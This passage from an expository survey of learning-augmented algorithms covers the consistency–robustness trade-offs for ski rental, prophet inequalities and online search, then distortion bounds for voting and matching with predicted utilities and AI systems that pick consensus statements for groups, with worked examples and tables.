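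These are averages, and each user receives either the reward model's choice or the safe one. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that mixing gives no robustness if a wrong prediction can have unlimited cost. Suppose the skier follows her forecast with probability ½ and otherwise rents for 100 days before buying. If it predicts a short season and she skis for 5,000 days, she pays 2,600 dollars on average, or 26 times the optimum. At 50,000 days, the ratio is 251. The λ rule avoids this because it changes the purchase date instead of choosing at random between a sensible date and never buying.

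### Offers that arrive one by one

Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, ask whether anything can beat the simple mixture in a well-known problem. A seller receives offers one at a time and must accept or reject each for good before she sees the next. She knows the probability distribution of every offer in advance, but not the amounts. We compare her average result with that of a prophet who knows all the amounts and takes the highest. If she accepts the first offer above half the prophet's average, her own average is at least half the prophet's.

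Without a prediction, she can't guarantee more. Suppose the first offer is certain to be 1, and the second is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. She averages 1 whether she takes the first offer or waits. The prophet takes the 100 when it comes and the 1 otherwise, and averages 1.99.

Now suppose she also gets a prediction of each offer, which can be arbitrarily wrong. She takes the first offer with probability x if the second is predicted to be 0, and waits with probability y if it is predicted to be 100. She averages about x + y if the predictions are right and about 2 − x − y if they are always reversed. The exact averages add up to 2, so any gain with right predictions is an equal loss with reversed ones. Divided by the prophet's average, the sum is 2/1.99, and it gets as close to 1 as we like if we make the second offer rarer and larger. So no rule can guarantee shares of the prophet's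 average, one for right predictions and one for wrong ones, that sum to more than 1.

The mixture reaches this limit. With c = ½, its two shares are ½ + p/2 and ½ − p/2, which sum to 1 for every p, so no rule can do essentially better when predictions are unrestricted. The limit depends on the problem, and elections have their own trade-off. In the jumper example, the two guaranteed shares sum to 1.17 because the safe rule secures more than half of the best value.

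### Conservative predictions

Brüstle and colleagues get a better trade-off by restricting the predictions. The seller now receives a single number, a conservative prediction of the highest offer, meaning one that never exceeds the actual highest offer. This rules out the reversal above, since the prediction cannot be 100 when the highest offer is 1. The prediction may still be far too low, but it is always at least α times the highest offer, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the prediction's quality.

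Their rule accepts the first offer that reaches both the prediction and a base threshold. They set the base threshold so that the cases where the highest offer reaches it account for three-quarters of the prophet's average. The seller doesn't need to know α, and her share is at least

½ + α³/4.

Her guarantee is therefore still the usual ½ when the prediction is uninformative, and it rises to ¾ when the prediction is exact. The mixture with p = ½ also guarantees ¾ when the prediction is exact, but only ¼ when it is uninformative.

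The choice of base threshold matters. Suppose the first offer is 1 and the second is 2 with probability ½ and otherwise 0. One textbook rule sets the threshold at the median of the highest offer, which can be 2 here. The seller then rejects the first offer even when an exact prediction shows that nothing better will follow, and her average is two-thirds of the prophet's.

A rule that guarantees half the prophet's average when predictions are uninformative cannot guarantee more than ¾ of it when they are exact. Suppose the first offer is 1 and the second is 10,100 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise 0. The prophet then averages about 2.01. A prediction that the higher offer will be 1 may be exact, which would mean the second offer is 0, or it may come from a forecaster who always predicts 1. With that forecaster, taking the first offer yields 1 and waiting yields 1.01 on average, so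 the decision maker must wait about half the time to average 1.005, roughly half of what the prophet gets. If predictions are exact, she gets nothing each time she waits after a prediction of 1. Even if she always takes the 10,100 when it is predicted, her average is about 1.51, or 75% of the prophet's.

If she knows α, she can guarantee a share of 1/(2 − α), and no rule can guarantee more. For α = 0.8, this is 83%, while the rule that doesn't use α guarantees 63%. With exact predictions, her guarantee is 100%.

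The guarantee depends on this restriction. If the prediction is higher than every offer, the seller rejects them all and gets nothing. If she knows that it is at most 25% too high, she can divide it by 1.25 and use the result. Dividing an exact prediction this way lowers its quality to 0.8 and the guarantee from 75% to 63%. As we saw, the highest of many reward-model scores is usually too high, so it is a poor choice for a conservative prediction. A lower confidence bound comes closer to meeting the restriction, but it typically holds only with high probability.

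### When mixing makes sense

Suppose a decision maker gives probability q to the prediction being right, and otherwise expects nothing from following it. If the safe rule gets exactly the share c in both cases, her expected share from mixing is

q(p + (1 − p)c) + (1 − q)(1 − p)c = pq + (1 − p)c.

This is a weighted average of q and c, so she maximizes it by following the prediction fully if q exceeds c and ignoring it if q is below c. With c = ½ and q = 0.6, following the prediction gets 0.6, ignoring it gets 0.5, and an even mixture gets 0.55. Mixing does as well as the better of the two options only when q equals c.

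Following a prediction requires less confidence in it if a wrong prediction still leads to something of value. With the length-biased scores, the plug-in rule gets 25% of the best value and a random pick gets 67%. Someone who thinks the scores are either accurate or biased in this way should follow them if she thinks the probability that they are accurate is above about 56%.

The only reason to mix is therefore concern about the worst case. But someone who cares only about the worst case shouldn't mix either, because (1 − p)c is highest at p = 0. Mixing suits someone who wants some of the benefit of a right prediction while limiting the harm from a wrong one. For example, she may insist on a share of at least 0.2 even if the prediction is useless. With c = ½, she can then follow the prediction at most 60% of the time. If q is 0.6, following it that often gives her an expected share of 0.56,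 which is 0.04 less than she would get from full trust.

Or she may want to limit how much she loses by not knowing whether the prediction is right. The mixture gets (1 − p)(1 − c) less than following the prediction would if it is right, and pc less than ignoring it would if it is useless. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1 − c, where both are c(1 − c). With c = ½, the larger loss is 0.25 for an even mixture and 0.5 for either following or ignoring the prediction completely.

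### Gradual and sudden decline

Consistency describes a rule's performance with perfect predictions, and robustness its performance with arbitrarily bad ones, but most real predictions are slightly wrong. A rule is smooth if its guarantee worsens gradually as the error grows. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) calls a rule brittle if its worst case is as bad with an arbitrarily small error as with an arbitrarily large one.

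The λ rule for skis is smooth. Kumar and colleagues prove that its cost ratio is at most 1 + λ + error/((1 − λ) × optimum), where the error is in days. Benomar and Perchet tighten this to

1 + λ + (1 + λ) × error/optimum.

Suppose the forecast is 100 days and λ = 0.5:

| Actual days | Error | Skier pays | Optimum | Ratio | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 149 | 100 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
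| 90 | 10 | 149 | 90 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 75 | 25 | 149 | 75 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 | 3.00 |

Using a forecast can lower the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a trader sees prices between 1 and 100 one at a time and must accept one, taking the last if she rejects the rest. Without a forecast, she can secure at least 10% of the highest price by accepting the first price of at least 10. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) gives a rule that uses a forecast of the highest price and has the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness. One version guarantees 20% of the highest price when the forecast is right (consistency) and 5% whatever happens (robustness). If the forecast is 20 or more, this version waits for a price of at least 20.

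Suppose the forecast is 20. If a price of 20 arrives, the trader accepts it and gets 100% of the highest price. If the highest price is 19.99, the forecast is off by only 0.01, but she rejects that price and may end up with the worst case, a last price of 1, which is about 5% of the highest.

Benomar and Perchet address this by drawing the threshold at random. With a suitable distribution between 10 and 20, the trader rejects a price of 19.99 less than once in 1,000 times. But the two guarantees fall from 20% and 5% to about 14% and 3.6%, and they hold only on average.

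*Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that avoids this loss. The older rule is brittle because its threshold jumps from about 7.4 to 20 when the forecast reaches 20. The new rule instead raises the threshold in a straight line, from 5 at a forecast of 5 to 20 at a forecast of 100. It keeps the guarantees of 20% and 5%. If the forecast is off by some factor, the trader still gets at least 20% divided by that factor. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two guarantees 10%, the same as with no forecast.

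This solution isn't always available. According to a result both papers cite, if the trader can sell a little at each price, every rule with the best trade-off is brittle, so smoothness requires giving up some consistency or robustness. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (2026) found a similar contrast in simulations of another problem, where a bidder raises her bids until one exceeds a hidden threshold. The cost of the best earlier rule came close to its worst case at fairly small errors, while the costs of two randomized rules rose more gradually.

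Whether a rule counts as smooth also depends on how we measure error, and *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) warns that a measure chosen to suit the analysis can artificially favour certain rules. In the mixture for choosing replies, let utilities run from 0 to 1, let the best reply be worth 1, and let p = c = ½. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the plug-in rule loses at most 2ε, so the mixture is guaranteed at least ¾ − ε, which falls gradually to ¼ as ε rises to ½. But if we limit only the average squared error over the baseline's replies, the plug-in rule can still pick a rare, overrated reply, as we saw. If that reply is worth 0, the mixture's guarantee drops at once to ¼, however small the average error.

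## Voting and matching with predicted utilities

When one decision affects a whole group, we may want the option with the highest total utility. Voting rules usually use only rankings, because people find it easier to order options than to put numbers on them. Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, but a model could predict that. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) studies voting rules that use every voter's true ranking and a prediction of the utilities behind it. The prediction may be arbitrarily wrong.

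There are n voters and m candidates, which could also be policies or restaurants. Each voter's utilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility of any candidate to the total utility of the elected candidate. A perfect rule has a distortion of 1. Consistency and robustness are distortions in this section, so smaller numbers are better, unlike with the shares in the previous section.

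### What rankings alone can guarantee

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives a simple example. Of 100 voters, 50 prefer *a* to *b* and 50 prefer *b* to *a*. If the rule elects *a*, its supporters may hardly care, valuing each candidate at about ½, while *b*'s supporters value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. Then *a* has a total utility of about 25 and *b* has about 75, a ratio of about 3. The same problem could arise if the rule elected *b*.

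With more candidates, the ratio can be much larger. Under plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, it is at most m². The winner has at least n/m first places, and each of those voters values the winner at 1/m or more, because a voter's favourite is worth at least the average. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) gives the slightly better bound 1 + m(m − 1), which is 91 for ten candidates. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that plurality's distortion is of order nm if there are fewer voters than candidates.

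No deterministic rule can do much better with rankings alone. Suppose 900 voters rank ten candidates. Every voter ranks candidate o second, and the other nine candidates get 100 first places each. If the rule elects o, every voter may care only about her favourite, in which case o has no utility to anyone and the distortion is unlimited. The Borda count, which awards points for every position in a ranking, elects o.

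If the rule instead elects another candidate, x, the 100 voters who put x first may value all ten candidates at 0.1 each. The other 800 may split their utility evenly between their favourite and o. Then x has a total utility of 10 and o has 410, a ratio of 41. For general m, the ratio is 1 + m(m − 2)/2, so every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least order m². Plurality's guarantee is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

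### What predictions can add

Now suppose a model predicts that all 900 voters split their utility evenly between their favourite and o. The predicted total is 450 for o and 50 for each of the others. The plug-in rule elects o, so its consistency is 1, but its robustness is unbounded because o may be worth nothing. Any rule with finite robustness must elect one of the others, which gives one-ninth of the best total when the prediction is correct. Requiring finite robustness therefore raises the best possible consistency from 1 to 9, or m − 1 in general.

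A prediction that only names the best candidate doesn't help. If it names o, a rule with finite robustness still can't elect o, so it elects some other candidate x. In the case where x had a total of 10 and o had 410, the prediction was correct, but the ratio was still 41. The consistency of such a rule is of order m², the same as without a prediction.

### A rule that uses predicted first-choice utilities

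Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give a rule that combines the predicted strengths with a count of first places:

1. For each candidate, add up the predicted utilities that the candidate's first-place voters assign to that candidate.
2. Keep every candidate whose sum is at least 1/λ of the largest sum.
3. Elect the remaining candidate with the most first places.

The trust parameter λ runs from 1 to m, and smaller values again mean more trust. At λ = 1, the rule elects the candidate with the largest sum and counts first places only to break ties. At λ = m, it matches plurality. Each voter's favourite is worth between 1/m and 1, so the plurality winner's sum is at least 1/m of the largest.

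If the prediction is correct, the distortion is at most λm. No candidate is worth more to a voter than her favourite, so the best candidate's total utility is at most the sum of voters' first-choice utilities. One of the m candidates receives at least 1/m of that sum from its own first-place voters, and the elected candidate receives at least 1/λ of the largest such amount from its own.

If the prediction is wrong, the distortion is at most m³/λ. The plurality winner has at least n/m first places and therefore a predicted sum of at least n/m². If the rule keeps this candidate in step 2, it elects a candidate with at least as many first places, and the distortion is at most m². If it drops the plurality winner, the largest sum exceeds λn/m². Each voter contributes at most 1 to a sum, so the candidate with the largest sum has at least λn/m² first places, and the elected candidate has at least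 as many. Each voter who ranks the elected candidate first has a true utility of at least 1/m for that candidate, so the candidate's total utility is at least λn/m³, compared with a maximum of n.

For ten candidates, the guarantees are:

| λ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 500 |
| 5 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

At λ = 1, the rule's consistency is close to the lower limit of 9, but its robustness is ten times worse than at λ = 10.

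No deterministic rule improves on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. Consider an election where every voter ranks o second, and half of the candidates, including o, are nobody's first choice. Another quarter of the candidates are popular and share most of the first-place votes. The model predicts that their supporters divide their utility evenly between their favourite and the candidates with no first-place votes, so each popular candidate gets a predicted utility of only about 2/m per supporter. The last quarter have λn/m² first-place votes each, but the model predicts that their supporters give half their utility to their favourite and half to o.

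If the rule elects a popular candidate and the prediction is correct, the distortion is of order λm. If it elects a candidate from the last quarter and the prediction is wrong, that candidate's supporters may be indifferent while nearly every other voter gives half her utility to o, which makes the ratio about m³/(2λ). Electing a candidate with no first places again risks an unlimited ratio.

### A small election

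Twelve neighbours choose what to do with an empty plot. They rank the options from left to right, and a model predicts the utilities:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Playground 0.45 | Garden 0.35 | Library 0.10 | Car park 0.10 |
| 4 | Library 0.70 | Garden 0.30 | Playground 0 | Car park 0 |
| 2 | Car park 0.60 | Garden 0.40 | Playground 0 | Library 0 |

Adding up each option's predicted utility among the voters who rank it first gives 6 × 0.45 = 2.7 for the playground, 4 × 0.70 = 2.8 for the library and 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 for the car park. With λ = 1, the library wins. With λ = 2, the cut-off is 1.4, which leaves the playground and the library, and the playground wins by six first-place votes to four. The plug-in rule adds up all the predicted utilities and chooses the garden, with a total of 4.1.

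To find out how badly each choice could turn out, we can use a formula from Caragiannis and colleagues. Take each voter who prefers a rival to the winner, and let her contribute 1 divided by the rival's position in her ranking. This is the most by which the rival could be better for her than the winner. Add up these contributions, and take the largest sum over all rivals. Dividing it by the number of voters gives the worst-case regret per voter, and the worst-case ratio is

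1 + m × (largest sum)/(first places of the winner).

If the library wins, its worst-case ratio is largest against the playground. Six voters rank the playground first and contribute 1 each, and two rank it third, above the library, and contribute ⅓ each. The sum is 6.67, so the ratio is 1 + 4 × 6.67/4 = 7.67. This happens if the first six voters care only about the playground, the library's four supporters are indifferent, and the last two give the library no value and everything else equal value.

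| Rule | Choice | Ratio if predictions are correct | Worst-case ratio | Worst-case regret per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Garden | 1.00 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| λ = 1 | Library | 1.21 | 7.67 | 0.56 |
| λ = 2 | Playground | 1.52 | 3.67 | 0.33 |

The general guarantees for four candidates are much weaker, with a consistency of 4 and a robustness of 64 at λ = 1, because they must hold for every possible set of rankings.

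The garden has an unlimited worst-case ratio but a lower worst-case regret than the library, so which option is better depends on the measure. The ratio is infinite when the chosen option's total is zero, even if the best option offers little. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that plurality's worst-case regret is at most ½ per voter and that no deterministic rule can guarantee less. In their experiments, choosing the option with the lowest worst-case regret gave better average results than any other rule they tested, even when they measured distortion. They use this approach on RoboVote, a website for group decisions.

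### How distortion grows with the error

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues measure error by the ratio of predicted to true utility. Let η be the smallest factor for which every predicted first-choice utility lies between 1/η and η times the true one. A perfect prediction has η = 1, and η can't exceed m because first-choice utilities lie between 1/m and 1.

We can now repeat the consistency proof with errors. The sum of all true first-choice utilities is at most η times the predicted sum, and the elected candidate's true sum is at least 1/η of its predicted sum. Each step costs a factor of η, so

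distortion ≤ η²λm,

and it never exceeds m³/λ. For ten candidates and λ = 1, the bound is 10 with perfect predictions, 22.5 if they may be off by a factor of 1.5, and 40 if they may be off by a factor of two. At a factor of three, it is 90, about the same as plurality's guarantee of 91. Someone who expects larger errors than that and cares about the guarantee should therefore ignore the predictions.

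If the model overestimates every first-choice utility by the same factor, the rule's choice doesn't change, because it compares only sums. Errors do harm when they differ between groups of voters. For example, a model that mistakes forceful language for strong preferences could overestimate the utilities of one candidate's supporters and underestimate those of another's.

### Assigning items to people

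Predictions are more useful in matching, where each of n people receives one of n items. Each person's utilities again sum to 1, and the rule takes people's rankings of the items as input. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, the best deterministic rule based on rankings alone has a distortion of order n². Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that predictions of each person's utilities for her top k items improve consistency without making robustness asymptotically worse.

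Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all rank three flats in the same order, and a model predicts these utilities:

| Person | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Cleo | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rankings give no reason to favour anyone. If the predictions are correct, the best assignment gives flat 1 to Ana, flat 2 to Ben and flat 3 to Cleo, for a total of 1.7. The worst gives flat 1 to Cleo, flat 2 to Ana and flat 3 to Ben, for a total of 0.5. Even if the model predicts only first-choice utilities (k = 1), we know to give Ana flat 1, which makes the total at least 1.2.

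Using the predictions does not reduce robustness, because every efficient assignment already has a guarantee of n². An assignment is efficient if no group of people could trade items so that all of them do better. In any such assignment, at least one person gets her first choice. If nobody did, suppose each person points to whoever holds her favourite item. Following the pointers, we eventually return to someone we have already passed, and the people in this loop could all get their favourites by trading. The person who gets her first choice has a utility of at least 1/n, and no assignment has a total above n, so the ratio is at most n².

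In matching, a rule can therefore choose the efficient assignment with the highest predicted utility, using the true rankings rather than the prediction to check efficiency. In voting, by contrast, candidates with fewer first-place votes have worse guarantees, so a rule that chooses a less popular candidate because of the prediction is less robust.

Suppose the rule maximizes the predicted utility that people receive from items in their own top k. In the truly best assignment, some people may get an item outside their top k. Each of them would be at least as happy with any of her top k items. We could give k of these people different items from their top k, because each has k items to choose from and the others have taken at most k − 1. If we choose the k who get the most utility in the best assignment, they will receive at least k/n of the total utility that all of these people get in that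 assignment. So with correct predictions, the distortion is at most 1 + n/k.

For 100 people, this bound is 101 with k = 1 and 11 with k = 10. With all 100 utilities, the rule finds the best assignment, so its consistency is 1. Its robustness is 10,000 in every case. This guarantee is very weak, but no deterministic rule without predictions can improve on its order of magnitude.

### A coin toss between two rules

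All these limits apply to deterministic rules. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues remark that a randomized rule can do much better on average. It tosses a coin and follows the prediction if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, it applies a good randomized rule that uses only the rankings. By the mixture bound from the previous section, the consistency is at most 2, and the robustness is at most twice that of the rule used on tails.

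For voting, we can use a simple rule on tails, and Caragiannis and colleagues give a version of its proof. Half the time, the rule elects a candidate uniformly at random. Otherwise, it elects each candidate with probability proportional to their harmonic score, which counts a first place as 1, a second place as ½, a third place as ⅓ and so on. Let W be the best candidate's total utility, and let H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/m, so that the harmonic scores sum to nH.

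A uniform pick has an average total of n/m. With the harmonic scores, the best candidate wins with probability at least W/(nH), because a voter's r-th choice is worth at most 1/r to that voter. The harmonic pick therefore has an average total of at least W²/(nH). The uniform pick gives a good ratio when W is small and the harmonic pick when W is large, so the distortion is at most 2√(mH) in either case.

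For ten candidates, H is about 2.93 and the bound is 10.8. The coin toss therefore has a consistency of 2 and a robustness of about 22. The deterministic rule has either a consistency of 10 and a robustness of 1,000, or 100 for both. In matching, letting people choose items one after another in random order has a distortion of order √n, so tossing a coin gives a consistency of 2 and a robustness of order √n.

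The election where everyone ranks o second shows why this works. A deterministic rule either elects o and risks a total of zero, or never elects o. The coin toss elects o half the time if the predicted utilities favor it, and its average total is still positive if o is worthless. But the group votes only once and may end up with a worthless o. Caragiannis and colleagues consider randomized rules most practical when the group draws many times from the same distribution, or when the voters are well informed or indifferent to the outcome.

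### When costs are distances

In another line of research, voters and candidates are points in a space, such as a political spectrum, and a voter's dissatisfaction is her distance from the winner. The distortion is the winner's total distance from the voters divided by the lowest total for any candidate. Without predictions, the best deterministic rules have a distortion of 3 for any number of candidates.

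Distances help because they rule out the worst cases. In the earlier example, 900 voters rank o second, and in the utility model o could have been worth nothing. With distances, suppose the best candidate is y. Eight hundred voters are at least as close to o as to y, so if one of them is at distance d from y, then o is at most 2d from y. Switching from y to o therefore adds, for each of y's 100 supporters, at most twice the average distance of the other 800 voters from y. Since those voters outnumber y's supporters eight to one, o's total distance exceeds y's by at most 25%.

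Berger, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Metric Distortion with Predictions*, show that in this setting it does help to predict only the best candidate. For any setting δ from 0 up to but not including 1, their rule has

consistency (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) and robustness (3 + δ)/(1 − δ).

With δ = ⅓, these are 2 and 5. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first, and the predicted candidate gets extra points. All voters then steadily take points away from whichever remaining candidate they like least, and the last candidate with points left wins.

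No deterministic rule has a better trade-off, even with two candidates. Suppose candidates a and b are 2 apart. Of 300 voters, 200 prefer a and 100 prefer b, and the model predicts that b is best.

- If the rule elects a, the prediction may be correct. The 200 voters may live almost halfway between the candidates and the 100 voters exactly at b. The total distance is then about 200 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 400 for a and 200 for b, a ratio of 2.
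- If the rule elects b, the prediction may be wrong. The 200 voters may live exactly at a and the 100 voters almost halfway. The total distance is then about 500 for b and 100 for a, a ratio of 5.

Berger and colleagues also bound the distortion when the prediction is nearly right. Let g be the distance between the predicted candidate and the best one, divided by the voters' average distance from the best one. With δ = ⅓, the distortion is at most 2 + g/2 and never more than 5. For every δ, the guarantee is no worse than the 3 available without a prediction as long as g is at most 2.

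The underlying rule without predictions can elect a candidate even when every voter prefers the same other candidate. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) corrects this flaw and keeps the distortion at 3. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) uses a poll of first choices as the prediction in an approval vote, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. With the best setting for a correct poll, the distortion is at most about 4.24. If the poll assigns up to 10% of first choices to the wrong candidate, the bound at the same setting rises to about 4.86.

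Distances can also help with matching. In *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (2026), people and items are points on a line, and a model predicts the whole assignment. The rule has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 3. It first finds a set of assignments that are safe in the worst case, then uses the prediction to choose among them, like the choice among efficient assignments above.

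### Asking voters about intensity

We can also ask people how strongly they feel instead of predicting it. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies rules that use voters' rankings and each voter's answers to a few questions about her utilities. If each voter reports only her utility for her favourite candidate, the rule can add up the reported values for each candidate and elect the one with the highest sum. This is the λ = 1 rule with answers in place of predictions, and by the same proof its distortion is at most m.

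If each voter states the values of her top t candidates out of m, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/t. With ten candidates, this bound is 10 for one question per voter, 4 for three and 2 for nine. When there are many candidates, it is better to search each ranking for the points where utility drops sharply. We can ask each voter for the value of the candidate in the middle of her ranking, compare it with the value of her favourite, and continue in the upper or lower half. Amanatidis and colleagues keep the distortion below a constant that does not depend on the number of candidates, using on the order of (log m)² questions per voter.

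If each answer is within a constant factor of the truth, the guarantees worsen only by a constant factor. For the one-question rule, answers off by a factor of up to 1.5 raise the bound from m to 2.25m, as the same errors in predictions did. Amanatidis and colleagues also replace numerical questions with comparisons such as "Is this candidate at least twice as good for you as that one?", which voters should find easier to answer.

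The bounds for numerical answers hold even if a voter's utilities don't sum to 1. But the answers must then be on a common scale, and a voter who multiplies all her answers by 100 could decide the election alone. If each voter's utilities must sum to 1, however, a voter whose life depends on the result has no more influence than one who merely has a favourite.

### If the rankings are wrong

The guarantees for voting and matching assume that the rankings are true and that the predicted utilities agree with them. If a model gives a voter's third choice a higher utility than her first, a developer can rearrange the predicted values to follow the ranking. This never increases the largest error, whether measured as a difference or a ratio.

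Wrong rankings do much more harm. Rankings can be wrong because people misreport their preferences to get a better result, or because a model guessed them from things people wrote. Suppose the recorded first choice is wrong for a share f of the n voters. With m candidates, the plurality winner has at least n/m recorded first places, of which up to fn may be wrong, so its true total may be as low as (1/m − f)n. The distortion bound rises from m² to m²/(1 − fm). With ten candidates, the bound goes from 100 to 200 if 5% of first choices are wrong. If 10% are wrong, there is no bound, because the winner may not be any voter's true first choice.

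The rule that relies on predicted strengths is even more sensitive. With ten candidates and λ = 1, it may elect a candidate who has only 1% of the recorded first places, so errors in 1% of the rankings could remove its guarantee.

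## Choosing for a group from predictions of each member's opinion

The voting rules above use rankings that voters provide. But when a language model writes the options, there can be too many for anyone to rank. Some systems therefore predict what each member of a group would think of every option and choose an option using only those predictions, so they have no true rankings to limit the harm from wrong predictions.

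### One statement for the whole group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system of this kind at DeepMind. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The system then took three steps:

1. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements that the group might agree on.
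2. A reward model scored every candidate once for each member. It read the question, that member's opinion and the candidate, and predicted how strongly the member would agree.
3. A welfare function combined the members' scores into a group score, and the system chose the candidate with the highest one.

Bakker and colleagues used best-of-N with 16 candidates, giving each candidate a score for the whole group. To train the reward model, they had participants rate their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale, then turned the ratings into 10,434 pairs in which one person clearly preferred one statement to the other.

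The welfare function has a setting ρ for aversion to inequality:

W = (average of u^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ)).

This is the mean at ρ = 0 and the geometric mean at ρ = 1, and it approaches the lowest score as ρ grows. Suppose three members' predicted scores are 6, 6 and 2 for one statement and 4, 4 and 4 for another. The first statement has the higher mean (4.67 against 4) and geometric mean (4.16 against 4), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 2).

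Bakker and colleagues assume for simplicity that scores are comparable between people, but learning scores from comparisons leaves their overall level undetermined. If we add 10 to one member's scores, every candidate's mean rises equally, so the same candidate has the highest mean. But a different member may now give a candidate its lowest score, which can change which candidate has the highest minimum. Choosing by the mean therefore requires only the gaps between scores to be comparable, while choosing by the minimum also requires the levels to be comparable.

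### What participants preferred

The participants themselves rated the statements that the reward model selected. Groups preferred these statements in more than 70% of comparisons with statements from the same language model when it was prompted but not fine-tuned. They also preferred them, by a smaller margin, to statements from the fine-tuned model without the reward model's selection. In a regression on the ratings, fine-tuning had an effect of 0.40 and selection added a further 0.12. On topics absent from training, the effects were 0.35 for fine-tuning and 0.26 for selection.

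When participants also rated the opinions of the other members of their group, they rated their favourite of the system's statements above their favourite of those opinions 65% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since nobody had written the opinions as compromises. On questions that divided a group, every member at least mildly agreed with the same one of the system's statements in 41% of rounds.

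The system sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling them. Those members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the group's particular opinions and were not just pleasant to read.

The paper shows the accuracy of the individual predictions only in a chart, so we know less about it. The reward model was better than six simple methods at predicting which of two statements a participant preferred. Those methods included choosing the longer statement and choosing the one that shared more words with her opinion. A second round of data raised the model's accuracy by only about 1%.

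The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with a high average also tended to satisfy the least satisfied member. Another reason may be that the levels of the scores are undetermined.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) developed this work into the Habermas Machine, which also revises its statements in response to participants' criticisms. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues also report that groups were less divided after using the system, but not after merely sharing their opinions. According to the abstract, quoted in the blog post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), the statements also gave dissenting views a prominent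 place.

These results concern the finished statements, and people can like a statement even if the system predicted their opinions poorly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well such tools perform.

### A slate of statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) produces a slate, a list of statements that may contradict one another, because a single statement can't represent people who hold opposing views. The slate has a maximum total length, and each view should get space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The paper extends earlier work by Fish and others, whose guarantee required perfect predictions.

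The algorithm learns about the participants through two kinds of query, which a language model can answer:

- A rating query asks how a given participant would rate a given statement.
- A writing query specifies some participants, a rating level and a maximum length. It asks for the statement within that length that the most participants would rate at that level or higher.

Four parameters describe how wrong the answers can be:

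| Parameter | Query | Meaning | Value if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Rating | Largest error in any predicted rating | 0 |
| γ | Writing | Supporters of the statement, as a share of the most that any statement could get | 1 |
| δ | Writing | How far supporters' ratings may fall below the requested level | 0 |
| μ | Writing | Share of the allowed length that the language model effectively considers | 1 |

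Boehmer and colleagues added μ because the language model GPT-4o often wrote statements well below the length limit. If μ is 0.5, a statement generated with a limit of 80 words only has to compete with the best statements of up to 40 words.

### What counts as fair representation

Suppose nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite view. A slate with one short statement for each view represents everyone but wrongly suggests an even split. The requirement is therefore that every participant must be matched to one statement, and each statement's length must be proportional to the number of people matched to it.

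With 100 participants and 200 words, each person controls 2 words, so 20 people together can claim a 40-word statement. The slate fails the requirement if 20 people would all rate some 40-word statement at 5 or higher, but each rates their own matched statement below 5. The same applies to other lengths and ratings.

The algorithm builds the slate as follows:

1. Start with the highest rating level and with all participants unmatched.
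2. For each possible length, ask for statements that as many unmatched participants as possible would rate at the current level. Ask again for every higher level.
3. Predict the unmatched participants' ratings of each statement, and count as supporters those whose predicted rating reaches the current level.
4. If the statement with the most supporters has enough of them to pay for its length, add it to the slate. Match it to just enough supporters to pay for it, taking those with the highest predicted ratings, and repeat from step 2.
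5. If no statement of any length has enough supporters, lower the rating level by one and repeat from step 2. Stop when everyone has a statement.

### The guarantee with imperfect answers

Boehmer and colleagues prove that the slate meets a weaker version of the requirement, in which ratings may fall short by 2β + δ and a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large to have a claim.

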